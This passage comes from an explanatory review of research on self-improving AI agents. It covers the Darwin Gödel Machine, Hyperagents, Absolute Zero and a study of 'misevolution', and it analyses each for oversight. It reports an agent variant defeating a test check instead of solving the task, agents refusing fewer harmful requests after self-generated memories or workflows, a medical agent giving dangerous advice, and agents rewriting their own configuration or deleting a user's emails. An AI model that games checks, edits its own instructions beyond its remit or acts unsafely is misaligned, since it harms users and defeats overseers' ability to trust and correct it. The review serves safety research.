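Without the archive, one bad change became the starting point for everything after it, and the system barely improved. The archive also kept two agents that scored below their parents but were ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where better agents write better changes, mattered less than the archive. When the starting agent wrote every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. The full system's scores had a standard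 deviation of 2.3 points across three Polyglot runs, so the gaps on that benchmark are probably not just luck.

Some of the improvements depended on the underlying language model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet did even better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 59.5 per cent compared with 19 for the starting agent. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini was only about one point better than the starting agent when either Claude model replaced o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, though a gain of one point is weak support. Overseers should therefore repeat their tests when the model changes, even if the agent's code stays the same.

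The safeguards included a sandbox, strict time limits and limited network access. The agents could change only their own Python code, and nobody used them for real software development. People monitored the scores and code changes and could undo any change using the archive's records, but nobody had to approve a change before it entered the archive. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour, but they acknowledge that selecting only for benchmark scores could accidentally introduce security weaknesses. A change that weakened security without affecting any coding task would have passed the filter.

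In a separate experiment, one variant earned a perfect score by defeating a check instead of solving the problem. Zhang and colleagues used the lineage record to trace the change responsible. They had hidden the checking code from the agents because agents cheated this way more often when they could see it. Hiding a check therefore helps but does not make it secure. A lineage record is also useful only if someone inspects it, and people may see no reason to do so when the score is perfect.

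The Darwin Gödel Machine is open-ended only in how it searches for better agents. It judges agents by their scores on a fixed benchmark, and the agents cannot edit the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. An agent that solved every task would become ineligible as a parent, because the system would have nothing left to improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve alongside the agents, as in a truly open-ended process. Overseers could then no longer compare the first agent with the last on a fixed scale.

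### When the improvement procedure can change too

Several groups have built on this design. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by estimated clade metaproductivity, a measure of how well an agent's descendants perform, and Group-Evolving Agents, from the University of California, Santa Barbara. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a related system, Live-SWE-Agent, that rewrites its own tools while working on a task. A reviewer can inspect a new version of the Darwin Gödel Machine before anyone uses it, but Live-SWE-Agent uses its changes within the same task.

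*Hyperagents* is the original group's direct successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the earlier system, people wrote the step that turns failure logs into instructions for the next change, and the agents cannot edit it. The design also assumes that getting better at its tasks makes an agent better at changing itself. This is reasonable for coding, because changing its own code is a coding task, but an agent that learned to write better poetry would not become better at editing its code.

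A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including the meta agent's own code. On Polyglot, this system improved about as much as the original. The researchers then tried it on two tasks outside ordinary coding: predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and writing the reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives each method's median test score from five runs, where higher is better.

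| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, starting meta agent writes every change | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |

The starting agent's score of zero in paper review exaggerates the improvement. It gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. The clearer result is that hyperagents matched the version adapted by hand without needing human customisation. The difference between the two was not statistically significant.

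The researchers also tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving other agents. They prevented further changes to the meta agents and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The starting meta agent produced no improvement in 50 iterations, while meta agents from earlier hyperagent runs produced substantial improvement. The meta agents from those runs had invented a persistent memory and a way of tracking performance, among other things. These features leave records that could also help overseers, but habits can build up without review in a memory that the system designs for itself.

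For an overseer, the main change is that approving the original improvement procedure no longer determines how later versions will be produced. In the main experiments, the language model, the test tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents did stay fixed. Comparisons between versions are meaningful because the scoring was fixed. The researchers also report preliminary experiments in which the system could change how it chose parents. They do not claim to have shown unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

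### A model that sets its own training tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, let a language model write its own training tasks. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, this system changes the model's parameters. The starting model had already learned from human text, but the additional training used no tasks or answers written by people. It works as follows:

1. The model looks at a few earlier tasks and proposes a different one, such as a short program with an input.
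2. Python runs the program to find the correct output, and the system discards the task if the program fails.
3. The model tries to work out a missing part, which may be the output, a suitable input or the program itself.
4. Python checks the answer, and the model receives rewards for both proposing and solving.

The reward for proposing depends on how often the model solves the task in $n$ attempts. If the share of successful attempts is $\bar r$, the reward is

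$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The purpose is to discourage tasks that are trivial or impossible. Zhao and colleagues say that it gives the highest reward to tasks of moderate difficulty, but this depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the average reward is

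$$1-p-(1-p)^n.$$

With eight attempts, this is highest when the model succeeds about 26 per cent of the time. With 100 attempts, it is highest at a success rate below 5 per cent. The number of attempts therefore determines how hard the system makes its own curriculum.

The reward can also favour tasks that the model solves only by luck. Suppose a program scrambles a number in a way that the model cannot follow, then outputs the remainder when the result is divided by four. The model can only guess, so it succeeds a quarter of the time. With eight attempts, the task earns an average reward of 0.65, almost the maximum, though practising it might teach the model nothing. Learning progress would stay low on such a task.

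With this method, models with 7 billion parameters gained an average of 10.9 to 15.2 points in mathematics, although they had practised only on code. Across mathematics and coding, the trained system scored an average of 1.8 points higher than earlier models that had learned from tasks written by people. Larger models gained more from the training.

Python gives overseers a fixed and reliable check on whether an answer is correct, but not on whether a task is worth learning or the reasoning is acceptable. Zhao and colleagues report that a version based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, occasionally produced worrying chains of thought, which they call an "uh-oh moment". They call for more work on training that takes safety into account. A few passages from one model do not show what it would do if it could act, but the reward for solving tasks depended only on the answer and its format,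 so it did nothing to discourage such reasoning.

### Testing safety before and after

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested more systematically whether self-change makes agents less safe. They examined changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow, and they use "misevolution" to mean self-change that leads to unintended or harmful results. Most of their tests measure how often an agent refuses harmful requests or carries them out.

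The table gives the main results for which they also tried a remedy. The before-and-after comparison does not apply to the tool test, which measured whether agents would adopt malicious code from outside.

| Route and measure | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory: harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
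| Memory: harmful coding requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory: unsafe actions in sales, service, medicine and finance | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Tools: malicious projects refused by Qwen3-235B | – | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow: harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful coding requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

All the tested models trained with the Absolute Zero method became less safe. Shao and colleagues repeated the training for 200 steps, tested safety every ten steps and found that it declined gradually, even though the tasks the models generated contained nothing openly harmful. An agent that operates a computer also lost its ability to recognise dangers such as phishing websites after training on a curriculum it had set itself. Extra safety training recovered only part of the loss.

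These comparisons can't show whether self-generated tasks weaken a model's safety more than other training tasks do, because further training of any kind might have had the same effect. A fair control would train the same model for just as long on ordinary tasks written by people. Several of the Absolute Zero models also started from base versions, which had not yet been trained to refuse requests, so they were less safe to begin with.

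A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of programming tasks and saved memories of strategies that had helped. With those memories in its context, it refused far fewer harmful requests, although the model itself was unchanged. The remedy was an instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently. Researchers could test whether the content of the memories mattered by comparing them with neutral text of the same length, as Arike and colleagues did in their study of goal drift.

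In a second test, agents received memories of past cases that customers or patients had rated highly. One medical agent, whose memories showed reassurance earning good ratings, told a patient with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing. The researchers wrote these memories, so the 71.8 per cent average shows how easily misleading memories can influence an agent, not how often agents acquire them.

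They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent built up its own memory. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to associate refunds with good ratings. An overseer who had extrapolated from the first 50 rounds would have missed the collapse. However, each check used only ten questions, so the timing is approximate. An agent that answered 20 per cent of such questions unsafely would still have an 11 per cent chance of giving ten safe answers in a check.

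**Tools.** Agents based on eight models each received 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair led the agent to write a tool, and the second let it reuse that tool where security mattered. On average, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely. The paper's introduction gives a figure of "over 76%", which is close to the result for GPT-4o, the worst of the eight, and not the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 56 per cent, but it was also the judge, so its judgements may have been biased in its own favour.

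About half of the unsafe cases involved a faulty tool, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. An automatic scan of each new tool would therefore miss about half of the failures, even if it found every faulty tool. Shao and colleagues propose a second check whenever an agent reuses a tool, but they did not test this. They also did not compare these agents with ones that write new code for every task. Those agents might make just as many mistakes, in which case storing and reusing tools would not be the cause.

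In the other tool test, the researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Without a warning, the best model refused only 27 of the 371 samples (7 per cent). Telling it to assess safety first was the most effective remedy in the study, but even then it refused only 69 per cent. A warned agent might also refuse harmless projects, so overseers need to test it on both harmless and malicious ones.

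A program called AFlow searched for the workflow, or arrangement of steps, that solved the most coding tasks. The workflow it found made three separate attempts and chose the best. But the selection step tended to pick detailed answers, and for a harmful request the most detailed answer was often the most dangerous.

A simple calculation suggests another reason for the fall in refusals. If each attempt refuses 36.3 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all three refuse is

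$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048.$$

The measured refusal rate was 5.6 per cent, about what would be expected if the three attempts were independent and the workflow refused only when all of them did. Attempts at the same request are not independent, so the close match may be partly luck. The result still shows how a system can become much less safe without any change to the model. Reviewing each part separately would not reveal the problem.

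The remedies for memory and workflow recovered only a fifth to two fifths of the lost safety. Most were a sentence or two added to a prompt, so stronger remedies may do better. The original losses are harder to dismiss because they occurred in systems that were improving at coding or learning from success, where an overseer who tracked only performance would have seen progress. A system that changes itself therefore needs a safety test as well as a performance test after each change.

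Zhang and colleagues suggest including safety among the criteria by which the Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents. This would stop the search from favouring unsafe agents merely because they solve more tasks. But some agents might find ways to pass the safety test without being safe, so overseers would need a second test that is not used for selection. Zhang and colleagues also suggest adding a part that the system cannot modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest of it. This part would have to run outside the code that the agents can edit.

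### Reports of agents editing their own instructions

Evidence from outside controlled experiments is less detailed. Sakana AI, which helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, says it has seen firsthand how self-improving systems fail during two years of work on them. In its announcement of a research laboratory for self-improvement, the company mentions changes that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment, and agents that find shortcuts around their constraints. The company has little reason to exaggerate problems with its own systems, but a list of failure types does not show how often they occur.

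The most relevant of the OpenClaw reports that Sheth and colleagues cite is about the nightly job that added instructions to an agent's own configuration file. They attribute it to a source called CrewClaw and describe it in one sentence. They call the agent's action autonomous but do not say what the user had asked it to do. The agent might have been following instructions if the user had told it to keep improving itself, but not if the user had told it only to manage a calendar. The agent's logs, the dated versions of the file and the user's earlier messages could show whether it was. Without them, the report is a plausible second-hand account of a single case.

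According to Sheth and colleagues, who cite a separate 2026 work, OpenClaw users can install "Self-Evolve" skills that let an agent change its configuration, prompts and memory without asking for confirmation. Anyone can check this by reading a skill's instructions and the permissions it grants, but that wouldn't establish what agents have done with such skills or whether the changes caused harm.

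The third report, which Sheth and colleagues attribute to Flynn, is about the agent that deleted a user's emails. The agent lost an instruction, though people could easily mistake this for another case of an agent rewriting its own rules. Sheth and colleagues blame the process that condensed its memory, but in their introduction they write only that the agent "lost or failed to preserve" the instruction.

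These reports are too few and too thinly documented to show how common the problem is, but one precaution against it is easy enough to take anyway. A simple program can compare the agent's instructions every day with an approved copy stored outside the agent. In the first case, that would have revealed the new instructions within a day instead of two weeks, whoever had asked for them.
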